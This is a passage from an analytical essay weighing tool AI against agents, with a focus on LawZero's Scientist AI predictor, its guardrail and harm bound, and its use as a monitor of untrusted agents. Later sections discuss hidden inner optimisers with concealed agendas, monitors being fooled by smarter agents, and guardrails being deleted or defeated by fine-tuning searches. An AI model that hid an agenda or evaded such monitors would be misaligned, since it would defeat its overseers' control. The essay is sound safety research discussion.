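The bank gains more from dropping the officer's review as the AI improves. Removing her would only have doubled the bank's speed with the original AI, but it makes the bank about 100 times faster with the newer, faster one.

A bank with a backlog can also hire more officers to work side by side. Each application still takes 10 minutes to review, but the bank gets through more of them. This wouldn't help a high-frequency trading firm, because a slow trade is worthless no matter how many the firm can make at once. Gwern thinks this is why nobody stepped in quickly when faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital ran up huge losses in 2012. No firm in that business could stay profitable with many people between its programs and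 the market.

### What the loan officer is worth

The calculation leaves out the mistakes that the officer catches. Suppose her time costs $60 an hour, so each review costs $10, and she catches nine out of ten serious mistakes. If the AI makes a serious mistake in one application in 100, reviewing everything is worthwhile if a mistake costs the bank more than about $1,100. If the AI improves to one serious mistake in 10,000, the threshold rises to about $111,000. A bank might then stop reviewing car loans but keep reviewing loans for office towers.

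So as the AI improves, the review causes more delay and becomes less valuable as a check. The reviewer may also get worse at the job. Gwern describes this happening in "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to look for blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by leaving most of the game to the program and choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the person on the opposing team made a mistake, including slips of the mouse. In the end, people helped mostly by preparing openings before the game.

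Chess is unusually well suited to removing people, because losing a game does little harm and everyone agrees on what winning means. Gwern accepts that unusual situations, regulation, fear of rare disasters and fear of many copies failing at once (for example, if someone hacked a whole fleet of drones) may slow or even stop the adoption of agents. He concludes that buyers will usually prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse. This preference creates pressure toward agents, but a bad enough disaster could outweigh it.

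### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's intelligence argument would apply even if nobody minded waiting for a reviewer. It starts from the fact that a learner gains far more from some data than from others. In *active learning*, the learner chooses which examples to query.

Suppose a laboratory wants to find a new alloy's melting point, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Each test heats a sample to one temperature and shows whether it melts. If the laboratory picks temperatures at random, it needs about 2,000 tests to narrow the answer to a range of one degree. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs 10. In general, the number of tests needed to narrow the range to a fraction ε of its original width grows like 1/ε with random choices but only like log(1/ε) with good ones.

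A learner that chooses its own examples can also find situations that are missing from other people's records. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a predictor trained on records of careful driving has seen very few skids. Gwern remarks that such a system might be safe in that it isn't an agent, but unsafe because it performs badly outside routine conditions. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human games, and by Gwern's account this made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that no human game contained.

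These are strong reasons to involve choice somewhere in training, but the finished system needn't do the choosing. The laboratory's method is a few lines of code that a technician could work through by hand. A model trained on the results could predict the melting point without having chosen any tests. Google's chess network learned from Stockfish's scores without playing a game, and Meta's robot model learned from the mistakes of people steering the arm.

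Gwern also uses "action" very broadly, to include what an AI does in the outside world, which training examples it uses, how long it computes before answering, and which parts of its input it focuses on. Transformers do the last of these through a built-in mechanism called attention, so every modern text predictor already takes "actions" in this sense. Much of Gwern's evidence is about choices like these, made inside a computation or a training run. It shows that such choices improve learning, but not that a system learns better if it can also send emails and spend money.

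### An agent that can sit still

Gwern supports the intelligence argument with what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, in which case it behaves exactly like a tool. Anything a tool can do is therefore among the things an agent can do. If *V*(π) is how well a system performs when it follows policy π, then

max *V*(π) over all agents ≥ max *V*(π) over all tools

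because the highest value in a larger collection can't be lower than the highest value in a part of it. Where acting doesn't help, the best agent does as well as the best tool, and where acting does help, it does better.

Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful and then stop, and that it has a long enough future for its experiments to be worthwhile.

The second assumption can easily fail. Suppose a shop earns $100 a day by following a tool's advice on prices. An agent takes over and experiments for 30 days, earning $50 a day, which costs the shop $1,500. There is a 50 percent chance that it finds prices that bring in $110 a day, so the expected gain afterwards is $5 a day. The shop would need another 300 days, on average, to recover the $1,500, so a beach shop that opens for one summer should keep the tool. An agent that knew these odds would skip the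 experiments, but a newly installed agent has to learn them first.

The proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, whereas a developer has a fixed budget and gets whatever system training finds. A larger collection of possible systems is harder to search. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build, can need much more computation to train, and may or may not learn more from each example. The proof holds for unlimited resources, but which system performs better on a given budget is an empirical question.

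### A thin layer on a large predictor

The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave the best-known answer to that question in a 2023 LessWrong discussion. Barak agreed that agents are useful and that people will build them, but disagreed about where their intelligence comes from. In his view, training to predict a fixed body of data is the most effective known way to turn computation into intelligence, because a system that has to act and wait for a reward can't take trillions of learning steps. He compared the pretrained model, which supplies most of the intelligence, to a forklift, and estimated that pretraining takes 99.9 percent of the computation. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts then make comparatively small changes that turn the model into a chatbot or a stock trader.

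For example, by DeepSeek's figures, R1-Zero received only about one score in reinforcement learning for every 2.8 million tokens its base model had learned from in pretraining.

Barak's percentage is out of date for the leading companies, which by SemiAnalysis's estimate now use several times as much computation for training after pretraining as for pretraining itself. That later training is a much larger share of the total than it was in 2023. This shifts the evidence toward Gwern's view, since companies wouldn't devote so much computation to practice if more prediction gave the same results. But developers still begin with a large text predictor and then train it to act, which is poor evidence for any claim that agency has to come first.

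In Barak's view, most of the intelligence is in a predictor that has no need to act, and an agent is only a thin layer on top. This helps both sides of the debate about withholding planners. If it is correct, a developer who builds only the predictor gives up little intelligence, so defenders of predictors can aim for a system that knows a great deal. But anyone who gets hold of the predictor would need to add very little to turn it into an agent.

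### Services that finish and stop

In the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler expected the market to provide general abilities through a large collection of AI services, each built for a limited task, instead of through one agent with broad goals. One service might translate a document and then stop, another might design a circuit board, and a third might test the design. Gwern summarises Drexler as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

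Drexler's view allows a service to plan a great deal within its task, as route-finding software does. The service stays limited because somebody else sets the task, the budget and the deadline. This makes his view a better reply to fears about one all-purpose agent than to the argument that people will add planners to predictors.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 prominent agents, 13 of which are platforms that businesses use to set up agents for jobs such as updating customer records. These platforms usually permit fewer actions than other agents do. HubSpot's agents, for example, work mainly with a company's own databases and tools. Yet nearly all 30 run on general models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which can do far more than the products allow.

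The index can't show how common narrow services are compared with general agents, because Staufer and colleagues left out systems built for a single field and included only systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision.

### How much AI use is agentic

OpenRouter passes developers' requests to models from about 70 suppliers. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that agents generated 76 percent of the tokens OpenRouter handled in October 2026, up from 8 percent a year earlier. The October total was 790 trillion tokens, nearly 25 times January's.

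OpenRouter doesn't know who or what is sending a request. It scores each customer's access key on seven signals, such as how often the model calls tools and how many seconds pass between requests, then labels the key agentic, mixed or human, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026). One of OpenRouter's founders estimates that the service handles about 1 percent of global AI model use, and its customers are mostly developers, so the 76 percent may be well above the figure for all AI users.

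Agents' share of tokens also overstates their share of jobs. An agent rereads its instructions and notes at every step, and this repeated text makes up nearly 70 percent of the tokens in an average agent request. Suppliers charge a much lower rate for it. Suppose one agent job uses as many tokens as 100 chats. If agents account for 76 percent of tokens and chats for the rest, only about 3 percent of jobs are agent jobs. The jump from 8 to 76 percent is still strong evidence of growth, since OpenRouter measured both shares in tokens.

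In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. Active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who weren't software developers. The share of individual users who had given Codex a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Each week, more than a tenth of users ran three or more Codex agents at once. OpenAI sells Codex and employs several of the researchers, but the study draws on usage records, which are better evidence than a survey.

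Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) gives the study's comparison between Codex and ChatGPT:

| Users | Share of output tokens from Codex |
|---|---|
| OpenAI employees | 99.8% |
| Outside organisations | 63% |
| Individuals | 16.5% |

Only about 17 percent of active users at outside organisations used Codex, up from almost none in August 2025. A minority of heavy users therefore produced most of the organisations' output. The OpenAI figure is meant to indicate what happens when cost, access and training are no longer obstacles. It may overstate the effect, because OpenAI's staff program an unusual amount and have strong reasons to like the product.

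The company's main rival, Anthropic, has seen a similar change. In September 2025, it reported that 77 percent of businesses' uses of Claude through its programming interface involved automation, compared with about half of uses on its chat website. (Automation is broader than agency. A program that sends in 10,000 product descriptions for translation automates the work without an agent.) Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) then found that coding work was moving from the chat website to the programming interface, where Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, had become a large share of the sampled traffic. By Anthropic's count, the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

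The financial evidence is weaker. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts companies' spending on deploying AI at $177 billion this year, more than four times last year's figure. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic. Its figure is evidence of a large and growing market in which agents compete, but it covers every kind of AI and doesn't give the revenue from agents. Costs can also limit the use of agents. 凤凰网 reports that Uber's engineers used up a full year's budget for Claude Code in four months.

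### Agents with people still around them

These figures are evidence that people want agents, but not that human oversight will be removed, because someone can use an agent all day and still check everything it does.

Google DeepMind is a good test case because it has some of the world's best models, knows how to use them, and would gain a lot from faster research. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research and development as a whole. Some parts of the work were being automated, but people remained involved. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

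Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the speedup. Suppose every code change used to take the same amount of a programmer's time. If 12 percent of changes now take none and the other 88 percent take as long as before, programmers can make at most 14 percent more changes. If steering the AI through that 88 percent takes only a tenth as long as writing the code did, they can make about 11 times as many. The 88 percent figure could fit either case because it counts how often people are involved, not how long they spend. If programmers are many times faster, something else must be holding back the research as a whole, such as the time experiments take to run.

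A month later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. His claim can be squared with the October report, because AI can contribute a lot to research while people still set the pace, but it suggests that the report's finding may soon be out of date.

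Other companies remove people from some steps and keep them at others, as the bank does when it reviews one application in ten. Among the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, several programming agents ask for permission before they edit files or run commands. Some browser agents ask only before risky steps, such as logging in or making a payment. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent needs approval to complete a purchase. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, runs on its own once a user starts it. On six of the business platforms, an event such as a new email can start an agent, which then works without human involvement.

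Fear of rare disasters seems to affect these choices less than one might expect. Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclose no results from their own safety tests. Either buyers don't ask for the results, or they get them in private. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) concludes that rules and accountability for agents lag behind their commercial use. When one company supplies the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it, each can hope that the others will be liable. The law has some effect. Amazon threatened legal action over Comet because the agent didn't identify itself while shopping. But that dispute was about how an agent should behave on Amazon's website, and winning it wouldn't keep agents off the market.

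### Karnofsky's forecast, eleven years on and fourteen

In his 2012 essay, Karnofsky both proposed tool AI and predicted it, as he thought a tool should be the default picture of how a general AI would work. In 2023, Ben West asked LessWrong readers how that forecast and the replies to it had held up. One reader credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing generative AI, which in 2023 mostly answered questions and left the rest to people. But the reader thought Gwern was winning, because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could to make money.

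That judgement was bold in the year of AutoGPT, but it looks much better now. Of the 30 agents in the index, 24 came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. ChatGPT started in 2022 as something close to a tool and later became an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, collects 2025 statements in which OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI promoted agents. It argues that the companies build agents because customers want them and investors are excited about them.

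Karnofsky was right about the first few years. He was also right that software able to run as an agent can usually run as a tool, as in today's products, where the same model may answer a question in one window and book a flight in another. He was wrong about which use would grow faster. This record supports Gwern's economic argument. The evidence for the intelligence argument is more mixed, because pretraining on fixed text produced most of the progress up to 2023, and reinforcement learning became a large part of the work only afterwards.

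### Who can afford to refuse

General pressure to build agents doesn't mean that every developer must build them. A non-profit such as LawZero has no customers to lose, although competition may still keep companies from adopting its design. Some customers, such as an insurer pricing flood cover, mainly need information. A company can also earn money from agents without building any, by selling access to its model to businesses that do. Most of the companies in the index buy their models this way. A developer that sells these businesses a bare predictor has resisted the pressure to build agents, but its customers still build them.

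The pressure toward agents can be strong even where a predictor has succeeded, as with AlphaFold. John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Turing Post, a newsletter, reports that Google moved Jumper to a team trying to catch up with rivals in coding agents, and that he left for Anthropic within months. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Google has disbanded the AlphaFold team and moved most of its original members to work on Gemini. Google had a limited number of excellent researchers and expected to gain more by putting them on its main product, though nobody had shown that predicting proteins was useless or that it needed an agent.

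The third premise of the argument against withholding planners is only that someone will want to add a planner, which can be true even if most developers don't. Suppose 20 developers each have a capable predictor and a 10 percent chance of turning it into an agent. If they decide independently, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of them does. Real developers watch each other, so once one of them is making money from an agent, the rest become more likely to follow.

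## The case for deploying predictors without planners

Defenders of predictors can accept that someone will want to add a planner, because they worry mainly about goals that a system acquires in training without anyone choosing them. LawZero's Scientist AI is the most detailed attempt to design a very capable system without such goals.

### Who said what

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the plan without equations. One part of a Scientist AI would propose theories to explain a body of data, and another would weigh those theories and estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Their paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* developed this plan into a mathematical argument.

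An ordinary language model learns what people tend to write, including flattery and lies. LawZero would first sort all its training data into two kinds. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems would go in as facts. Everything else would go in as a record that somebody said something, with the speaker, place and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward would become the fact that the society made this claim in 2025. Bengio and colleagues call this sorting *contextualization*. They specify what it must achieve but don't give a finished method.

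The predictor still has to infer which claims are true. When a record contains someone's claim that X, the training procedure makes "X is true" one possible explanation for the claim.

Suppose a hundred websites claim that a herbal tea cures colds, and the predictor starts by giving this a 10 percent chance of being true. There is a 90 percent chance that the sellers would put up the websites if the tea worked and an 80 percent chance if it didn't, so the websites raise the probability only to 11 percent. Then a clinical trial finds no effect, a result with a 10 percent chance if the tea works and a 90 percent chance if it doesn't. The probability falls to 1.4 percent. By contrast, a text predictor asked to continue one of the sellers' pages would probably go on praising the tea.

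*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a model trained on human text may learn to play malicious human characters. LawZero's answer is contextualization, under which the predictor would have to explain a villain's speech instead of continuing it. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work because a single fact can explain what many people say about it, so a model that represents facts can account for the data more compactly. They present this as an assumption to test. Their full design also requires training from scratch, because an existing language model has already learned to imitate.

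### No stake in the result

The tea example is a small case of what the predictor should calculate for every question. The target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from a set of starting beliefs and the data:

Pₙ(*y* | *x*) = P₀(*y* | *x*, Dₙ)

P₀ stands for the starting beliefs, which favour simple theories, and Dₙ for the *n* records in the data. The user supplies the statement *y* and any context *x*. The training error is zero only when all the predictor's answers match Pₙ. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest, although they can still be wrong if the data are limited or misleading.

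A forecaster can also become accurate by making the world fit the forecast. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team, Brazil, will lose at the World Cup, and then throws the game. To avoid rewarding such behavior, LawZero requires *consequence-invariance*, which means nothing in training may depend on the effects of the predictor's answers. Developers may add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

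Bengio and colleagues illustrate the mathematical version with a marker that starts at 0 on a line and moves one step left or right at a time. Whatever chance of moving right the predictor announces becomes the true chance, as long as it is between 25 and 75 percent. Every such forecast is accurate, so accuracy alone wouldn't stop a predictor from steering the marker to +5. But nothing in the setup distinguishes left from right, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat them as mirror images. Any pull toward +5 must come with an equal pull toward −5, so the predictor can't steer toward +5 from all positions. Bengio and colleagues point out that it could still steer toward 0, because a pull toward 0 is its own mirror image.

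A partly trained predictor will make lopsided errors anyway, so they require this symmetry only of the training process, not of each predictor it produces along the way. They concede that the requirement is hard to test from outside.

### A check before each answer

The trained predictor would also act as its own guardrail. The designers describe a harm in ordinary language. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software asks the predictor how likely that harm is if the answer goes out and how likely it is if the system stays silent. It withholds the answer if

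log-odds of harm with the answer − log-odds of harm with silence ≥ α

where α is a threshold set by the designers. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen.)

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55 percent, but the user doesn't receive this prediction because the predictor also estimates a 30 percent chance that sharing it would cause a listed harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 percent, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

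The rule applies to each answer separately, so small risks can add up. If each answer raised the odds of harm by 1 percent and fell just below the threshold, a thousand answers could multiply the odds by about 21,000. Bengio and colleagues say that whoever deploys the system must separately check, or assume, that the total risk stays acceptable. The rule also treats silence as safe, but silence could be harmful if the user is trying to save someone who has swallowed poison. Bengio and colleagues leave such cases to a separate analysis.

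### A bound on dangerous predictors

No real network will match the posterior exactly, and the main theorem concerns the networks that fall short. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the chosen harm, over the whole period of use, by more than a set limit. They prove that at every step of training

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

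If a huge number of networks were given random parameters and sorted into groups with nearly the same training error, R_shell would be the highest fraction of dangerous networks in any group. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can raise the dangerous fraction within any group. If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

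The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but showing that both numbers are small is difficult. The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing toward dangerous predictors. The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to many initially healthy users, the chatbot would have to wear them down over long conversations while the predictor wrongly passed one reply after another as safe. With 100 critical replies for each of 100 users, that makes 10,000 misjudgements. If 1 percent of the predictors in a group make any particular misjudgement, and the misjudgements are independent, the fraction that make all of them is

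0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

They warn that the 1 percent is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume the misjudgements are independent. A single mistaken belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could cause all 10,000. If one predictor in 100 held that belief, the dangerous fraction would be at least 1 percent. Neural networks apply what they learn across many cases, so their errors are often related in this way.

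Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly for a real system. Testers could search for dangerous predictors among networks with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler fallback argument that doesn't depend on C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes as safe as an ideal predictor behind the same guardrail. However, the argument doesn't specify how much computing power is enough.

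### What the authors exclude

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement released with the paper in July, calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case does not cover misuse, agents built on the predictor, or harms the predictor fails to foresee because it lacks data or computing power.

Bengio and colleagues also exclude questions written to trick the predictor, tampering with the data or starting beliefs, and interacting predictors. In the April interview with Wiblin, Bengio said the guarantee is that the AI won't do something bad "of its own accord".

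### Forecasts that come true because of the forecast

One LessWrong critic objected to the 2025 proposal to ask for forecasts about a world that the AI doesn't influence. People ask for predictions in order to use them, the critic argued, so such forecasts would be less accurate. The 2026 design can include the effects of a forecast on its readers. It treats the release of a forecast as an action, and looks for a forecast *q* that is still correct after release:

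*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*))

If a bank's depositors read a trained predictor's forecast of a bank run, a forecast of 5 percent might keep them calm and a forecast of 90 percent might make them panic, so either could be correct once announced. Software outside the predictor then chooses between the two forecasts using rules that people have written and can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

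Sometimes no forecast stays correct once it is released. Suppose the chance of a run is 60 percent, but the central bank steps in whenever the forecast is above 50 percent, which cuts the chance to 10 percent. The software would then release a forecast of 50 percent, which has the smallest error.

This answers the worry about training, since training doesn't reward the predictor for favouring either forecast. But software that chooses a forecast based on the results it would have is a small planner, so a deployed Scientist AI would still contain a planner, in code that people can read and limit.

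### A planner hidden in the network

Training might also build an unintended planner inside the network, which researchers call a hidden or inner optimiser. Some critics think that training for accuracy favours one, because general problem-solving helps a system predict many things. A predictor with a planner inside it might answer accurately until an error would serve the planner's goal.

Bengio and colleagues replied in 2025 that a theory with a hidden agenda needs extra instructions, and that every 10 extra bits make it about 1,000 times less probable at the outset. They also argued that a network that used computation to plan a takeover would have less left for making good predictions.

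In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues add that the coordinated pattern of harmful errors should be rare, and that training doesn't reward it, whether the errors come from a hidden optimiser or from ordinary mistakes. The predictor can also support an answer with a chain of written statements and estimate the probability of each one. A hidden agenda should then either appear in the statements or make their probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. Bengio and colleagues concede that there could still be an optimiser whose reasoning never appears in words.

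The argument from rarity is weaker here than it looks, because multiplying small probabilities together leaves out the possibility that a single planner causes all the errors. A planner can be a short program, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues' theorem about imitation shows, and one short program could produce 10,000 coordinated errors as easily as ten.

A hidden optimiser would still need a goal other than accurate prediction. If it gave up accuracy for that goal during training, its error would rise and training would select against it. To survive, it would have to give dishonest answers only to questions unlike those in training. The theory doesn't determine how often training would produce such a system, so researchers will have to train predictors this way and examine them.

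### More objections from LessWrong

Raymond Douglas, who raised the chess-classifier objection, also argued that a superintelligent predictor might have several world models that fit the data equally well and choose the one whose answers suited it. In theory, a Scientist AI has no such choice, because it averages over all the models, weighting each by its posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a trained system might miss some good theories. They would give it every theory that human scientists have proposed, but it might still miss better ones that nobody has thought of.

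Another critic argued that a vague question has no single correct probability. If a user asks whether a new bridge will be "safe", they might mean that it won't collapse or that nobody will ever fall off it. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to treat the user's meaning as another unknown, which should make the guardrail more cautious when one reading is dangerous. They assume that the predictor will learn the range of meanings from enough contextualized data, and propose to test this with paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

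### Accidents and deliberate searches

LawZero's argument depends on dangerous predictors being so rare that training is very unlikely to produce one by accident. That rarity gives little protection against someone who deliberately searches for one.

In the chatbot example, a person drawing predictors at random would need about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ draws to find one that makes all 10,000 misjudgements. If the person can instead test for each misjudgement separately and keep every success while working on the next, each takes about 100 draws, and the whole search takes about a million. A step-by-step scorer makes the same difference for random moves in Go.

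Fine-tuning with a reward for harmful answers is a search of this kind. It gives the signal that consequence-invariant training leaves out, so C_bad could be as large as 1/R_shell. The bound would then be 1, which rules nothing out.

Most people with bad intentions wouldn't need a dangerous predictor, because they could take an honest one, delete the guardrail, and ask which action would best serve their goal. The theorem covers only predictors that still have their guardrail, so it places no limit on this misuse. Bengio told Wiblin that someone who wanted AIs to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent the accident.

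### Checking other people's agents

A predictor could still be useful after other developers have built agents. Bengio's *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* proposes using predictors as monitors that reject potentially dangerous inputs or outputs of untrusted agents. The agent plans, and the monitor only has to estimate how likely each proposed action is to cause harm.

Bengio and colleagues described the check in 2025. The predictor considers several plausible readings of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the proposed action breaks at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. For instance, a hospital's agent might propose deleting old patient records to free up storage, under a rule against harming patients. The deletion follows the rule if "harm" means only immediate injury, but breaks it if "harm" includes losing a record of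 an allergy. Because the second reading is reasonable, the predictor blocks the deletion.

LawZero could build a first version by fine-tuning an existing language model to explain what might go wrong with an action. This would be quicker than training a Scientist AI from scratch but would provide weaker assurances. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* questions the full plan but supports this part of it.

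The LessWrong critic who disliked forecasts about a world without readers also worried that an agent smarter than the monitor could fool it. Bengio and colleagues respond by requiring a monitor at least as capable as the agent it checks. This makes the monitor expensive. According to Wiblin's account of the April interview, a Scientist AI as large as the leading models would cost billions of dollars, far more than LawZero's philanthropic funding of about $35 million.

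A monitor must also avoid blocking too many harmless actions. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the monitor catches 99 percent of the harmful actions but wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the others. Each day it will block about 1,000 harmless actions and about ten harmful ones. The owner would be tempted to raise the threshold for blocking, so a monitor with few false alarms is much more likely to stay switched on.

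The four premises weaken this argument for building predictors less than they weaken the others, because it doesn't depend on anyone withholding a planner. But the monitor protects people only from agents whose owners choose or are required to run it.

### Borrowed time

Predictors might also need to be kept from becoming agents only for a limited time. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a third use for predictors, which was to help researchers build smarter AI more safely. Researchers could use them to ask whether a new training method would make a model deceptive and to design experiments to find out, and could build powerful agents only once they knew how to control them. It is far easier to keep a few predictors secure for five years than to secure all of them indefinitely.

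The plan would also avoid letting AI systems that companies don't trust design the next generation, which Bengio described to Wiblin as the most dangerous bet companies are making. But the plan works only if a capable predictor arrives before dangerous agents do, and Wiblin reports that critics fear Scientist AI will come too late to matter.

Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues made a related case for ordinary language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They suggest treating a language model as a predictor of what the world would produce under given conditions. A user could describe a world in which careful researchers had spent years on AI safety, then have the model predict their next paper. They consider this the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities from language models. Because prediction is a simple objective, they expect training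 to be more likely to produce a model that pursues only that objective.

The main danger they identify is that the model may predict text written by another AI. Suppose humans write 90 percent of the documents in some future year and AIs write the other 10 percent. Suppose also that one human document in 100,000 contains a brilliant solution to a safety problem, compared with one AI document in 1,000. If a user asks the model for a document with such a solution, there is about a 92 percent chance that the predicted author is an AI. If that AI would have written something harmful, an accurate prediction will be harmful too.

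Hubinger and colleagues recommend adding conditions that make a human author more likely, such as a date before powerful AI existed. This becomes harder the further a request goes beyond what people could have written. LawZero tries to avoid the problem by asking whether a statement is true instead of what an author would write.

### Planning where people can see it

Some jobs need an agent, and an AI that can't look things up or run programs would lose customers to one that can. Bengio and colleagues would put the agency in the scaffold around the predictor. The scaffold might search a database, add the results to the question and ask again, and the predictor would only estimate probabilities. A separate learned component could choose which tools to use, as long as its training rewarded only better predictions, not effects in the outside world.

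A LessWrong commenter thinks people will inevitably turn predictors into agents, but expects such agents to be easier to align than other kinds. A language model may take on some preferences from the character it is playing, but the commenter expects these to have little effect on an agent's overall behaviour, as long as the scaffold doesn't keep the model in one character for the whole task.

An agent built this way would also be easier to debug. If a delivery company's agent orders far too many vans, its engineers can check whether the demand forecast was wrong or the written goal left out the cost. An agent trained by reinforcement learning might have the forecast and the goal mixed together in its parameters. But the advantage shrinks if the company later trains the whole system on its results, because the training may add goals that aren't in the code.

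In the same discussion, another participant argued that the danger of conversion is no reason to avoid research on predictors in particular, because anyone who knows how to build an aligned agent could probably build a misaligned one with the same methods. The first commenter agreed. This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't make a missing planner a stronger barrier, because people could still convert predictors as easily as the critics claim.

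### The agent LawZero wants to build

LawZero doesn't intend to withhold planners permanently. Bengio told Wiblin that the next step after the guardrail is an agent that would choose actions by asking the honest predictor about them.

He told 80,000 Hours that "the same kind of math" would provide guarantees for this agent too. He hopes to keep the guarantee that the agent is extremely unlikely to cause harm because of goals nobody gave it. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a similar division of labour within Scientist AI, in which one component generates ideas and a neutral estimator checks them.

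The published theorem doesn't yet cover such an agent. LawZero lists agents among its current research directions, and Bengio and colleagues warn that training the predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure to steer the world. One way to avoid this would be to train the predictor first, freeze it, and then train a separate policy on its estimates.

That policy would tend to find actions whose danger the predictor underestimates, which is the problem Bengio warned about. The theorem concerns errors that line up by accident, but the policy's training would reward it for finding and exploiting errors, even if everyone involved meant well. To keep the guarantee, LawZero would have to show that the predictor's harm estimates remain reliable for the actions the policy finds.

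## Whether one developer can stop others from adding planners

Even if LawZero shows that its own agent is safe, someone else could combine the same predictor with a different planner, give it another goal and leave out the guardrail. The developer's ability to prevent this depends first on how outsiders access the model.

### Four kinds of access

A developer with a capable general predictor can publish its weights, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. It can instead keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an interface that takes in text and returns text, or through a narrower one that accepts only approved kinds of question and returns only probabilities. Or it can keep the model for its own staff.

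Each choice leaves outsiders different ways to add a planner:

| Access | Ask about actions and pick the best | Draw many outputs and keep the best | Run the model in a loop with tools | Train it further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interface that returns free text | Yes, unless the model refuses | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer sells this |
| Interface that returns probabilities | Yes, unless a screen blocks the question | Only if another model writes the outputs | Only if another model writes the commands | No |
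| Internal use only | No | No | No | No |

A developer that publishes a model's weights also permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

With a free-text interface, the developer can monitor customers' requests and refuse some of them. But the loop, the memory and the tools run on the customer's computer, so the developer sees only a series of requests. Customers can't change the model's parameters, but they can train another model on its answers, as *s1* did with reasoning from a Google model.

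An interface that returns only probabilities prevents outsiders from fine-tuning the predictor and stops it from writing plans or commands. But a user can have an ordinary language model write those and use the predictor only to choose among them, as in the repair of the shop's website. The interface therefore still supplies the part of a planner that is hardest to get, which is the predictions needed to choose well, while withholding only the ability to write the options, which people can easily get elsewhere.

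If a developer keeps a predictor for internal use, outsiders can't add a planner to it unless someone steals the weights, but the staff still have every way of adding one. They may well do so, since OpenAI's employees already rely on the company's agent far more than its customers do.

### What a question screen costs

A user who has the health line's nine probabilities can finish the planning on paper. An interface that returns probabilities therefore stops users from adding planners only if it also refuses queries about actions, which honest users need too.

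Suppose the developer refuses every question about what would follow from an action. A patient with a chest infection couldn't ask how going to hospital would change their risk of death, but could still ask what share of people in hospital die. In the earlier example, that figure misleadingly makes hospital look far more dangerous than home, although going there would halve the patient's risk.

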